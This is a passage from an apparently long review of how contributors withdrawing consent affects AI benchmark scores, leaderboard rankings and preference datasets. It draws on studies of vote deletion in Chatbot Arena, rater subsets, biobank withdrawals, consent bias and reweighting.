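Comparisons become harder when the maintainers add new questions. Suppose they replace the 50 withdrawn questions and B answers 30 of the new ones correctly, which brings its total to 710 of 1,000, or 71.0%. An evaluator could still compare the models on the 950 shared questions, but that would ignore the new ones. If A is still available, the maintainers can run it on the new questions. If it gets 28 right, its total on the new version is 703, which can be compared with B's 710.

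Maintainers could do this routinely by running a few *reference models* on every new version. The best candidates are models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. FHIBE's team tested published models of this kind, so it could run them again. A company that offers a chatbot only through its own website may update or retire it, and then nobody can test the old model on new questions.

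### Equating, as exam boards do it

Exam boards face the same problem every year. They can't reuse a paper that candidates have already seen, but a grade should mean the same thing each year. Many solve this by *equating*, which means converting scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. Often, the board puts some of the same questions in both versions. If this year's candidates do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. Any remaining difference in the results comes from the difficulty of the other questions, and the board adjusts for it.

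A benchmark's maintainers have an advantage over an exam board, because they can give both versions to the same reference models. Suppose ten reference models average 65.0% on the old version, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, and 63.8% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The maintainers can convert a score *x* on the new version to the old scale with

65.0 + (8.0 / 8.4) × (*x* − 63.8)

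B's 71.0% on the new version converts to 71.9% on the old scale, just below A's 72.0%, even though B did better than A on the shared questions. The conversion is exact only for the average reference model, so it is better to compare models directly on the shared questions when per-item results exist.

A more elaborate method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its simplest form uses the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the question as the model's opponent and the question's difficulty as the opponent's score. Shared questions make it possible to place scores from two versions of a benchmark on one scale, which nobody could do if the versions had no questions and no models in common.

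This method works only if the shared questions stay equally hard, which is doubtful for a public benchmark. Developers may train new models, deliberately or not, on questions that have been online for years. Those models will then do better on the old questions than on the replacements. The method would overestimate how hard the replacements are and inflate the new models' scores to compensate.

Equating is hardly worth the trouble after a handful of withdrawals. If a model passes 90% of the withdrawn questions and 70% of their replacements, replacing five questions out of 1,000 lowers its score by a tenth of a point, and replacing 50 lowers it by one point. But later versions share fewer and fewer questions with the first. If each version replaces a random 5% of the questions, the first version and the tenth share about 63% of them, and the first and the fiftieth share about 8%. The maintainers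 would eventually have to convert scores step by step through the versions in between. If each step has an independent error of half a point, the nine steps from the first version to the tenth have a combined error of about 1.5 points.

### Redaction as an alternative to removal

A maintainer can sometimes keep an item and remove only what identifies the contributor. The best-known experiment with this used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that helped start modern image recognition. In 2021 its makers blurred the faces of 562,000 people in the smaller set that researchers had used for competitions. The pictures came from Google Images, and the team wanted to protect the privacy of people who happened to be in them, rather than to respond to withdrawals.

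According to VentureBeat, the researchers found only a marginal loss of accuracy overall, and they planned to replace the original set with the blurred one. But the loss ranged from 13% to 60% in some categories, and models made more errors on objects that people hold or wear near their faces, such as harmonicas and masks. Accuracy also fell for two breeds of sled dog, which the researchers called strange because most of those pictures don't contain a human face. A maintainer who checks only the overall score after redacting a benchmark could miss changes like these.

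Blurring a face doesn't hide a tattoo or a birthmark, so Xiang and colleagues used an image generator to paint over bystanders in FHIBE's images, along with details such as number plates and credit cards. They altered about 10% of the images. They then compared models' performance on the images before and after the changes on four tasks, including pose estimation and face detection, and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that a maintainer can remove a passer-by without harming the test.

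Painting over a person may not work when the picture is meant to show that person. A face-detection test, for example, needs the face. Even the answer to a question about the background may depend on the person in front of it. When researchers masked the people in FHIBE's images and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to classify the scenes, accuracy rose for indoor scenes and fell for outdoor ones.

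Redaction might be more useful for the 623 images that show two contributors. If one withdraws, Sony could paint over that person and keep the picture of the other, who has not withdrawn. But if the two were hugging, the edited picture would be a different test, because Xiang and colleagues found that such contact is among the factors related to how well models detect people.

Text often allows smaller edits. Someone who asked a chatbot about caring for a parent might let the laboratory keep her question if it removed the name of the town and the parent's rare illness. European regulators accept anonymisation in place of deletion, so this could satisfy the law if nothing left in the text identified her. However, if the illness made the question difficult, removing it makes the question easier, and old scores no longer apply. Redaction also helps only contributors who don't want to be recognised.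 Someone who objects to how a company uses her words will want them removed altogether.

### What a replacement cannot restore

A replacement image matched on three attributes can still differ from the original in ways that affect a model's score, as FHIBE's own results show. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they had trouble with grey and white facial hair. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worse on people who use "he", partly because more of them were bald. If a bald man with a white beard withdraws and Sony replaces him with a clean-shaven man who has a full head of hair and is of the same age group and ancestry, these models may appear to have improved.

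Sony records 15 hairstyles, 16 poses and 16 types of scene, so it could ask for a closer match. But those attributes alone allow 3,840 combinations, more than twice the number of images it may have in reserve. The maintainer also has to choose among imperfect candidates, and choosing after seeing how models perform on them could favour one model over another. It would be safer to publish the matching rule in advance and pick the replacement before running any models on it.

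FHIBE does not replace people's judgements. Under the terms described in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), crowdsourced annotators can withdraw their personal information, but the outlines and body points they drew stay in the dataset. Keeping the outlines is reasonable. Agreement between annotators was above 90%, so an outline of an arm reveals very little about who drew it, and someone else could draw nearly the same one.

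A rater's vote is different, because the dataset is meant to record that rater's opinion. If one of the 13 multiracial raters in DICES withdrew, Google could recruit another multiracial adult of the same age and gender to judge all 350 conversations. But the new rater would have their own opinions, and might apply standards that had changed since the first raters did the work. Google would have to assume that race, age and gender determine what a person finds unsafe to treat the two raters as interchangeable.

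A survey researcher would reply that the 13 raters represent a larger population, so the dataset never needed this particular rater. That is a good answer if the maintainers want only the group's average and the rater's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with her opinions. It is less convincing for PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts and talked to the models available in 2023, because nobody can repeat a conversation with any model that its company has since retired.

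Rankings built from votes seldom need replacements, because the operator can refit the scores to the remaining votes. If a small group of raters loses a member, the evaluator can give the remaining members more weight. For example, if one of the 13 multiracial raters in DICES withdrew, each of the other 12 would count as 13/12 of a rater, which would keep the group's share of the total unchanged. The group's result would then depend a little more on each remaining rater.

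## How far scores and rankings move when contributions are removed

When a laboratory deletes one rater's 200 votes from a set of 50,000 and refits the ranking, the order of the models may stay the same or a different model may rank first. The number of votes removed usually matters less than which votes they are and how close the models' scores were beforehand.

### Random losses and worst-case losses

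Suppose 1,000 people compare two models, casting one vote each, and model A beats model B by 505 votes to 495. Someone who wanted to reverse the order with as few deletions as possible would delete 11 of A's votes, leaving A with 494. But if 11 voters withdrew for reasons unrelated to their votes, A would lose its lead only if all 11 had voted for A. The probability of that is

(505/1000) × (504/999) × … × (495/990) ≈ 0.0005

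or about once in 2,000 draws.

A larger random loss can overturn a lead this small. If 100 of the 1,000 voters left at random, B would lead about 15% of the time. If A had led by 550 to 450, B could not have overtaken it even if all 100 voters who left had voted for A.

A score's *standard error* is the amount by which it would typically vary if evaluators repeated the exercise with new voters. When a share *f* of the votes disappears at random, the score typically moves by

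standard error × √(*f* / (1 − *f*))

Losing 1% of the votes therefore typically moves a score by about a tenth of its standard error, and losing 10% moves it by about a third. Half the votes would have to be lost for the typical change to equal the original standard error. The rule is exact for simple averages and approximate for Bradley–Terry scores, and it assumes that the votes are independent.

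It also works for test questions. If a model scores 72% on 1,000 questions and 50 of them are removed at random, its score typically moves by about a third of a point. In the earlier example, losing 50 questions lowered the model's score by 0.9 points, a drop that random removal would rarely cause.

### The fewest votes that can change first place

Huang and colleagues studied the worst case. They asked whether deleting a very small share of the votes could change the top of a ranking, and if so, which votes. Trying every combination is impossible. A historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs, and vastly more sets of ten.

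They therefore used an approximation. They fitted the ranking once on all the votes, then calculated how quickly the gap between two models' scores would change if each vote counted for slightly more or less. If *I*ₙ is that rate for vote *n*, then deleting a set of votes *S* changes the gap to roughly

new gap ≈ old gap − Σ *I*ₙ, summed over the votes in *S*

The most damaging set consists of the votes with the largest *I*ₙ. Upsets have the most influence. If the fitted scores give a model a 90% chance of beating an opponent, a loss to that opponent affects the model's score nine times as much as a win does.

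Huang and colleagues used the approximation only to choose which votes to delete. They then deleted those votes and refitted the ranking exactly, so every reversal they report does occur when the votes are removed. They started with the most closely matched models and stopped at the first reversal. The search can still miss reversals, because several votes may have a large effect together even when none does alone.

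The table gives their results for five datasets judged by people. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they deleted 1% of the votes at random and repeated this 100 times.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Deletions that change the top group, using confidence intervals | Random 1% losses that keep the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 77% |
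| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | 100% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 100% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one preview version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another preview version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt was about packaging Python code and the other was about C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that most users would have preferred the losing answer in each case.

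This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions were practically tied to begin with. If losing 1% of the votes at random changes the leader in 23% of trials, the formula above implies that the leader's margin was less than a tenth of its standard error. The original ranking was therefore never a good reason to treat one version as better than the other.

Huang and colleagues also attribute the fragility to narrow margins. After they removed every vote involving the second-placed model, it took the deletion of 38 remaining votes to change the leader. After they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the original votes. They found similar fragility in basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Using a language model as the judge made no consistent difference to the fragility.

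Removing contributions changes MT-Bench's rankings less than Chatbot Arena's. MT-Bench's makers wrote 80 questions to separate models on skills such as reasoning and mathematics, and recruited expert judges, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think these choices explain much of the difference. But MT-Bench ranks only six models, of very uneven quality, whereas the Chatbot Arena dataset has 64, including several with close scores at the top, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the judges.

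### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

Arena also publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals. It draws many random samples from the votes, refits the scores to each sample and records the range in which each model's score usually falls. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own, so models with overlapping ranges can share first place.

Using these ranks, Huang and colleagues had to delete 29 votes from Chatbot Arena to change the group in first place, compared with two for the plain ranking. In Search Arena the number fell from 61 to 25, because they counted any change in the group, and adding a model to a shared first place can be easier than replacing the leader. In WebDev Arena, deleting 160 votes made the sole leader share first place. Confidence intervals therefore make most of these rankings harder to change, but 29 votes is still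 only about 0.05% of Chatbot Arena's 57,477.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, applied a stricter test, counting a reversal between neighbouring models only if the lower model's whole range ended up above the other's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the plain scores. They also searched for the fewest deletions that would change the leader, and needed five votes in Chatbot Arena and 179 in WebDev Arena. Huang and colleagues had needed only 18 in WebDev Arena. The two teams may have handled ties differently, but any such search gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of votes needed.

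The overall ranking is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured its stability with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Deleting 30 Chatbot Arena votes chosen to disrupt the ranking most lowered τ from 1 to about 0.994, which means only about six of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models swapped. Deleting 30 votes at random barely changed τ.

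Removing many more votes had very different effects in different datasets. Deleting every vote on the most influential model in Chatbot Arena, 6.2% of the total, changed the rank of 28 models, one of them by ten places. In MT-Bench, the same procedure removed 30.3% of the votes but changed no model's rank. Withdrawals could resemble this experiment if most of a model's votes came from one community, such as speakers of a particular language, and many of its members withdrew together.

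### What the worst case says about withdrawals

Huang and colleagues chose which votes to delete based on how the deletions would affect the ranking. People who withdraw usually don't know how their votes affect it, and they may leave because they regret a prompt or distrust a company. The two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena show that a withdrawal could change the top-ranked model, but not how often one would. The random deletions are a better guide to how often, although real withdrawals may not be random either.

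The worst case becomes realistic if people withdraw to change the ranking. A developer's employees could vote on a public site for months, calculate which of their votes had hurt the company's model, and ask the operator to erase only those. The operator could make this harder by removing all of a person's votes or none. But that rule might conflict with a contributor's legal right to have only some of her data erased, and it wouldn't stop people who used several accounts.

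### Removing people instead of votes

A contributor who withdraws usually takes all her votes with her, and those votes may follow a pattern. She may always prefer the shorter answer, or the one that refuses to give medical advice. Treating her votes as separate random losses would then understate the effect of her withdrawal.

Suppose 50 people cast 20 votes each, and A leads B by 505 votes to 495. If one person who voted for A 16 times and for B four times withdraws, the order reverses, and B leads by 491 votes to 489.

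Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each person casts *m* votes and the correlation between two votes by the same person is ρ, the variance of the change is larger than for independent votes by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each person casts 20 votes and the correlation is a modest 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the typical change is 1.7 times as large. If five of the 50 people left at random, B would come out ahead about 27% of the time, compared with 15% if 100 unrelated votes were removed. Huang and colleagues note that one person may judge several prompts, which breaks the independence assumption behind Arena's confidence intervals.

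To simulate withdrawals properly, researchers need to know which votes came from the same person. The Chatbot Arena records that Huang and colleagues describe contain the prompt, the two models and the vote, which isn't enough to identify votes from the same person. Kirk and colleagues linked every PRISM rating to a numbered participant, so anyone could delete some of the 1,500 participants at random, recalculate the models' scores and repeat this thousands of times.

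*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a simulation for an alignment benchmark. The study repeatedly drew random subsets of MT-Bench's 65 judges and ranked the six models using only those judges' votes. The average judge cast about 52 votes, so losing two average judges would remove more votes than the 92 in the worst case, though very probably not the same votes.

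The rankings moved only slightly. With grades decided by majority vote, a typical model's best and worst ranks across the subsets were one place apart. A statistical method that estimates each judge's strictness and reliability, and gives partial credit where judges disagree, reduced this gap to two-thirds of a place. Answers had about seven grades each on average, which helps explain the stability, because losing one judge changes a majority only when the vote was close.

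Bonagiri and colleagues ran the same test on a dataset about abusive language with eight judges and one about the accuracy of summaries with 169 judges. The rankings never changed, but each dataset ranks only two systems, and their scores were far apart. In a medical dataset with six systems and two judges, ranks moved by about one place with every method. These experiments support the conclusion that a ranking changes little when judges withdraw, provided many people have judged each answer and the systems differ clearly.

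Removing a contributor can also change a ranking more when it is built from ratings than from pairwise choices. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts rank images, left out one expert at a time and compared each new ranking with the full panel's, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation averaged 0.975 when the experts had chosen between pairs of images and 0.953 when they had rated each image separately. The top of the ranking was less stable. On average, between one and two of the ten best images changed under pairwise choices, and about three under ratings. These were small expert panels judging beauty, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots, but they suggest that a benchmark built on ratings needs more people than one built on pairwise choices to withstand withdrawals equally well.

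### When a whole group of raters changes

A random subset of judges has roughly the same mix of people as the full set. Jha's *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested a more drastic change by replacing one kind of judge with another. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons among six models.

Crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in the same order, even though they often disagreed about individual answers. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These disagreements largely cancelled out in the totals, and a model's share of wins typically shifted by about two percentage points.

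Such a shift is more likely to change a ranking when more models fall within the same range of scores. Jha estimates that changing the group of raters has a 28% chance of reordering at least one pair among six models, an 86% chance among ten and a more than 99.9% chance among twenty. He assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their scores shift independently. Real rankings often have tighter clusters, which would make a reordering more likely.

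Replacing all the raters is more extreme than a withdrawal. If a dataset gave both groups equal weight and every expert then left, the scores would move about half as far. By the same calculation, the chance that at least one pair of models would switch places would be about a third in a ranking of ten and more than 98% in a ranking of twenty. A swap between the fourteenth and fifteenth models is unimportant to most readers, but it may matter a great deal to the companies that made them.

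When withdrawals create ties, evaluators need a rule for settling them. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half the items, so Jha tried five ways of handling ties. Four produced the same ranking. The fifth, a hypothetical rule that favoured whichever answer appeared first, changed the rank of four of the six models, because the raters had chosen the second answer far more often. Evaluators should therefore fix the tie rule before anyone withdraws. Otherwise, a change in the ranking may come from the rule rather than the withdrawals.

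### Training on fewer examples

The older evidence on erasure concerns classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023), in *Delete My Account*, simulated people using their right to erasure in four datasets, ranging from 830 records of breast scans to 30,162 records from the American census. They deleted a growing share of the records and ran four standard types of classifier on the rest. They deleted records at random in some runs, and in others made certain people more likely to leave, such as those with high incomes or malignant tumours.

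The classifiers were scored by F₁, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Random deletion made the scores fluctuate, especially in the two small datasets, but on average they fell little except at very high deletion rates. Biased deletion lowered scores more when it depended on the category the classifier had to predict, but the extra drop was mostly negligible until about 20% of the records had been deleted.

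In the census data, where the task was to predict income, deleting more married people noticeably hurt the classifiers' performance, while deleting more people under 45 had little effect. Losing data unevenly across groups matters when the difference between the groups is related to what the system has to learn. Dam and colleagues appear to have drawn the test records from the reduced datasets too. If so, the results reflect both a worse classifier and a different test.

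A reward model is also a kind of classifier, but the 20% figure may not apply to it because it is a large neural network that learns from text. The most relevant recent experiments come from research on cleaning preference data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of finding unreliable judgements in four preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI, then trained language models on the data left after removing those judgements.

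One experiment removed between 10% and 40% of the judgements, starting with those that reward models supported least. It then trained the language model Llama3-8B on the remaining judgements without a reward model in between, and used a separate reward model to score its answers, with higher scores being better.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
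|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Only UltraFeedback shows a steady decline, reaching 9% when 40% of the data was removed. In HelpSteer2, removing 10% did far more harm than removing 40%. The amount of data removed can't easily explain this, which suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs.

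The choice of which judgements to remove made a bigger difference. Yeh and Li had six reward models vote on each judgement and deleted those that a majority rejected. The score rose in all four datasets, including from 6.00 to 7.29 in Anthropic-HH. Some of the deleted judgements concerned vague prompts, such as a simple greeting, that gave the raters little to choose between. Developers can evidently lose a large part of a preference dataset without making the resulting chatbot worse, as long as the lost judgements are poor. Contributors who withdraw are unlikely to remove only poor judgements. Someone who leaves because her conversation was too personal may have written the kind of detailed, serious prompt that is most useful for training.

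Yeh and Li scored the finished chatbots and did not measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices after some of its training data is removed. No published experiment seems to have measured this while removing whole contributors. Such an experiment would need several training runs on both the full and the reduced data, because two reward models trained on identical votes from different random starting points will also disagree on some answers. If removing one rater's 200 votes from 50,000 changes the model less than a new starting point does, nobody could detect the effect on its accuracy. The removal might still noticeably change the model's predictions on a subject that few other raters had asked about.

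### No before-and-after study of real withdrawals

Every result so far comes from a simulation or from deletions that researchers chose for their own purposes. No published study appears to have measured an alignment evaluation before and after contributors withdrew consent.

WildChat's maintainers could measure the effect of real withdrawals by comparing results from before and after they removed the users who asked to leave, if they still have a legal ground for using the old version. The operator of a ranking could avoid that legal difficulty by measuring the change when it carries out a request. Before deleting a rater's votes, it could refit the ranking without them, record how far each score moved, and publish only the combined changes for everyone who left that month.

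Without data on real withdrawals, simulations have to assume who leaves. Dam and colleagues looked for research on which people use their right to erasure, found none, and had to invent plausible patterns. A simulation of PRISM would have the same problem. It could show how far the scores move when 50 participants leave at random, but not whether 50 actual leavers would move them further.

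## Whether the people who withdraw differ from those who stay

A simulation that removes 50 PRISM participants at random shows the likely effect of real withdrawals only if the people who leave resemble those who stay. If they differ, losing a few of them can change a result more than losing many participants at random.

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Half of the 200 raters over 60 call it unsafe, as do a fifth of the 800 younger raters, for a total of 260 people, or 26%. Then 100 of the older raters withdraw, half of whom had called the answer unsafe. The dataset now has 210 unsafe votes from 900 people, so the figure drops to 23.3% because older raters have gone from 20% of the panel to 11%. If 500 of the original raters had left at random instead, the figure would typically have moved by only 1.4 points.

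When a share *f* of the raters leaves, the average changes by

*f* × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

In the example, that is 0.1 × (23.3 − 50), or −2.7 points. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce the shift. With 100,000 raters, losing half of them at random would typically move the figure by 0.14 points, but losing half of the older raters would still move it by 2.7.

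### How many people withdraw, and when

Biobanks seldom publish their withdrawal rates, as Broekstra, Aris-Meijer and colleagues (2021) note in *Motives for withdrawal of participation in biobanking and participants' willingness to allow*. The best recent figures come from UK Biobank, which contacted about 425,000 participants after someone offered de-identified data for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), 276 people had asked to withdraw by 22 May, or about one in 1,500. Of these, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds and 109 were still undecided. Most of those who confirmed chose "no further use", the fullest form of withdrawal.

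Most requests arrived within 48 hours of a minister's announcement to Parliament, before UK Biobank had begun emailing participants. Earlier press reports that insurance companies were using the data led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and earlier reports about researchers in China led to 166, slightly more than the 158 confirmed by 22 May after the 2026 incident. About 2,000 of the roughly 500,000 volunteers have withdrawn fully since they joined.

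The way an organisation handles requests may also affect the number. By 22 May, 146 of the 217 people who had asked UK Biobank by email had confirmed their withdrawal, but only 12 of the 59 who had telephoned. Staff gave more information to people who seemed not to have seen any, and some then decided to stay. (People who telephone may also have been less certain to begin with.)

The Norwegian biobank HUNT lost a much larger share after it wrote to its participants in 2002 about genetic research on their stored blood. *If you give them your little finger, they'll tear off your entire arm* (Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,187 people, or 1.9%, withdrew their samples. But most gave new samples in the next round of recruitment. They had probably misunderstood the letter, which asked for a reply only from people who wanted to leave. HUNT has since recorded just 42 withdrawals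 from that next round and 126 from the one after.

Larger numbers come from England's national data opt-out, which lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. Unlike a withdrawal, an opt-out doesn't require the patient to have agreed to anything first. It also covers most research at once, while a withdrawal usually covers one project. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months of 2026, roughly 0.1% of the population. The minister, James Frith, attributed the rise to media interest in the NHS's new data platform. He told MPs he was worried about mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind the platform's software.

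A campaign with a deadline had a far greater effect in 2021, when the government planned a central database of family doctors' records. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) count 1,339,862 new opt-outs in June of that year, which raised the share of registered patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. The share was 5.40% in January 2024, so few of these people can have changed their minds.

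If people withdrew at UK Biobank's rate, a percentage calculated over the whole dataset would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point, however much they differed from those who stayed, because the change can't be larger than the share of people who leave. At the English opt-out rate, it could change by five points. Results for small groups could change much more at either rate.

### Who leaves

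The 2021 campaign changed who opted out. At the end of May, the rate was highest among people aged 70 to 79. A month later, it was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37%, and had more than doubled among those in their forties. Women opted out more often than men (5.53% compared with 4.41%). Rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, but Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with how deprived an area was. A maintainer therefore can't assume that the next people to withdraw will be similar to those who have already left.

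In an American study of long COVID, participants counted as withdrawn were younger and less educated than those who stayed. *Enrolling and retaining a representative population in the NIH Researching COVID to* (Berry, Gander and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of those who withdrew had a college degree, compared with 66.5% of those who stayed, and that more of them had a disability. The study counted 21.7% of its 14,527 participants as withdrawn, but 63% of this group had simply missed three visits in a row. Only 28% had declined to continue, about 6% of all participants. Participants also had to return for years, so the results may reflect who can keep appointments more than who would ask a laboratory to delete their votes.

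People who stop taking part usually leave their data behind. Melham and colleagues note that the Swedish biobank LifeGene keeps using the samples and data of participants it has lost touch with. Researchers studying people who left the dating app Grindr found that only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Figures on who stops taking part are therefore a poor guide to who withdraws.

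A consent study can show whether people who refuse differ in the thing being measured only if it includes data on them. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias in a chart-review prostate* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes such data because an ethics board let the researchers read the medical charts of 2,202 American veterans without written consent. All the men were due for a first prostate biopsy. Doctors had also asked them to join a separate study that took blood, and the researchers compared the 1,238 who had agreed in writing with the rest.

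Both groups had a median age of 64 and almost the same racial mix. Yet the biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who agreed and 69% of those who did not. A study limited to the men who agreed would have put the rate five points below the true figure of 63%. The researchers adjusted for age, race, blood test results and other factors, and still found that the odds of cancer were 59% lower among the men who agreed. The gap may be smaller, because in separate analyses the odds were 47% lower among non-Black men and 22% lower among Black men.

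Other studies find differences in the opposite direction. In *REPRESENT*, which covers more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, those who consented to research were older than the rest and more likely to have cancer, but less likely to have dementia. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health* and found less bias when researchers included everyone who didn't object (opt-out) than when they asked people to sign up (opt-in). Withdrawal is closer to opt-out consent, since people stay in unless they act. But only two of the 15 studies used opt-out consent, so the evidence is thin.

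For alignment evaluations, the opinions of people who withdraw matter more than their age or health. Ursin and colleagues interviewed people who had left the HUNT biobank and found that commercial use of their samples troubled them most. Participants who had stayed expressed very similar worries but were more confident that the biobank would look after their interests. Only eight of the 573 former participants whom the researchers contacted took part, so the sample was highly selected as well as small. Broekstra and colleagues surveyed 2,615 members of a Dutch biobank about what might make them leave, and the reasons concerned harm to society or to themselves. However, all of them were still members and may not know what they would actually do.

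Raters who distrust a company may judge its chatbot much more harshly than other raters do. If so, withdrawals prompted by distrust would bias an alignment evaluation more than they would a medical study that lost the same share of people, because distrust of a company probably has little to do with a volunteer's blood pressure. Nobody appears to have measured this difference.

### A selective loss that Sony could measure

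Before publishing its image benchmark, FHIBE, Sony removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them. These people did not withdraw. The removed images were about a quarter of those that had passed the earlier checks on quality and consent forms.

Compared with the images they kept, the images Xiang and colleagues removed more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people whose ancestry was in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The researchers suspect that their own rules encouraged this. Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, so a fraudster could earn more by claiming to live in a richer country. The higher payments for pictures of older people created a similar incentive.

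Older people were already scarce in FHIBE, so the removals unintentionally reduced a group that mattered to the measurement. Fraudsters may have lied about the age or ancestry of the people pictured, which weakens the comparison. But Sony at least had labels to compare, which a maintainer wouldn't have if it deleted everything about a person who withdraws.

### When people withdraw together

Contributors may also leave in protest. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this in *Data Strikes*, using a film recommender trained on a million ratings by 6,040 people. In a *data strike*, people delete their ratings but may keep using the service. When a random 30% of users went on strike, the system lost about half of the benefit of personalizing its recommendations. With a dataset 20 times as large, it lost 37% of that benefit.

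Much of this damage fell on the strikers themselves, because the system no longer had data on their tastes. People who stayed lost 25% of the benefit in the smaller dataset and only 4% in the larger one. These figures are more relevant to a chatbot ranking or a reward model, which can serve people without a record of their past votes.

When people who shared a trait went on strike, recommendations usually worsened more for others with that trait than for everyone else. When half of the women went on strike, the system's success at picking out films that people liked fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When half of the under-18s went on strike, the effect on the remaining under-18s was nine times the effect on older users. These changes are small, and a strike by artists slightly improved recommendations for other artists. Still, the general pattern suggests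 that if members of a minority withdrew from a preference dataset, a reward model trained on the remaining data would predict that minority's preferences less well.

Raters who withdraw because they object to how a company uses an evaluation can help that company by making its product look safer. Suppose a tenth of raters oppose the sale of a chatbot to an army. Of these, 80% call its answers about weapons unsafe, compared with 40% of the other raters, so the overall figure is 44%. If the objectors withdraw, it falls to 40%.

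People who withdraw in protest might have more influence by refusing further work. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between withholding new data and deleting old data, and argues that the power of deletion depends on whether regulators make companies retrain or delete their models. It also discusses helping a company's competitors, which for raters could mean taking their judgements to a rival evaluation. A maintainer could publish the number of withdrawals beside each score, so that readers would at least know about the protest.

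Withdrawals would probably never reach 30% of contributors. The 2019 simulation took this figure from surveys in which about a third of consumers said they had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. UK Biobank's experience suggests that far fewer people act when they have to write in to leave a project. But annotators who work for the same company could organise more easily than half a million strangers, and organisers could focus on the people who had cast the most votes.

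### Reweighting, and when it fails

*Reweighting*, or giving more weight to the remaining members of a depleted group, can correct some selective losses. In the opening example, each of the 100 older raters who stayed would count twice. The operator of a Bradley–Terry ranking can do the same by multiplying each vote's term in the sum by the voter's weight.

Reweighting works if the people who left a group held much the same opinions as those who stayed. That would not be the case if raters who had called the answer unsafe were more likely to leave, and made up 70 of the 100 older raters who withdrew.

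| Who leaves | Unsafe, before reweighting | Unsafe, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 100 older raters, 50 of whom said "unsafe" | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| 100 older raters, 70 of whom said "unsafe" | 21.1% | 22.0% |

In the last case, reweighting restores the older raters' share of the panel but recovers less than a fifth of the lost 4.9 points. An evaluator who saw only the remaining data couldn't tell which case applied. The prostate study is a real example of the problem. The men who agreed and those who refused had the same racial mix, so weighting by race would have changed almost nothing. The difference in cancer rates also remained after adjustment for several other factors.

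Evaluators also cannot reuse a correction from earlier research. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures for the Use of Residual* points out that the direction of consent bias varies between studies, and concludes that researchers cannot control for it. That conclusion is too pessimistic when evaluators know something about the people who left their own study, but the variation is a good reason not to assume that the people who leave are always, say, the harsher critics.

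Reweighting also makes a result less certain. With the older raters counted twice, the average from the 900 who remain is about as precise as one from 833 equally weighted raters. The loss of precision is greater in small groups. If ten of the 13 multiracial raters in DICES withdrew, each of the remaining three would have to count as more than four people, and if all 13 withdrew, reweighting could not restore the group.

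### Keeping details of people who have left

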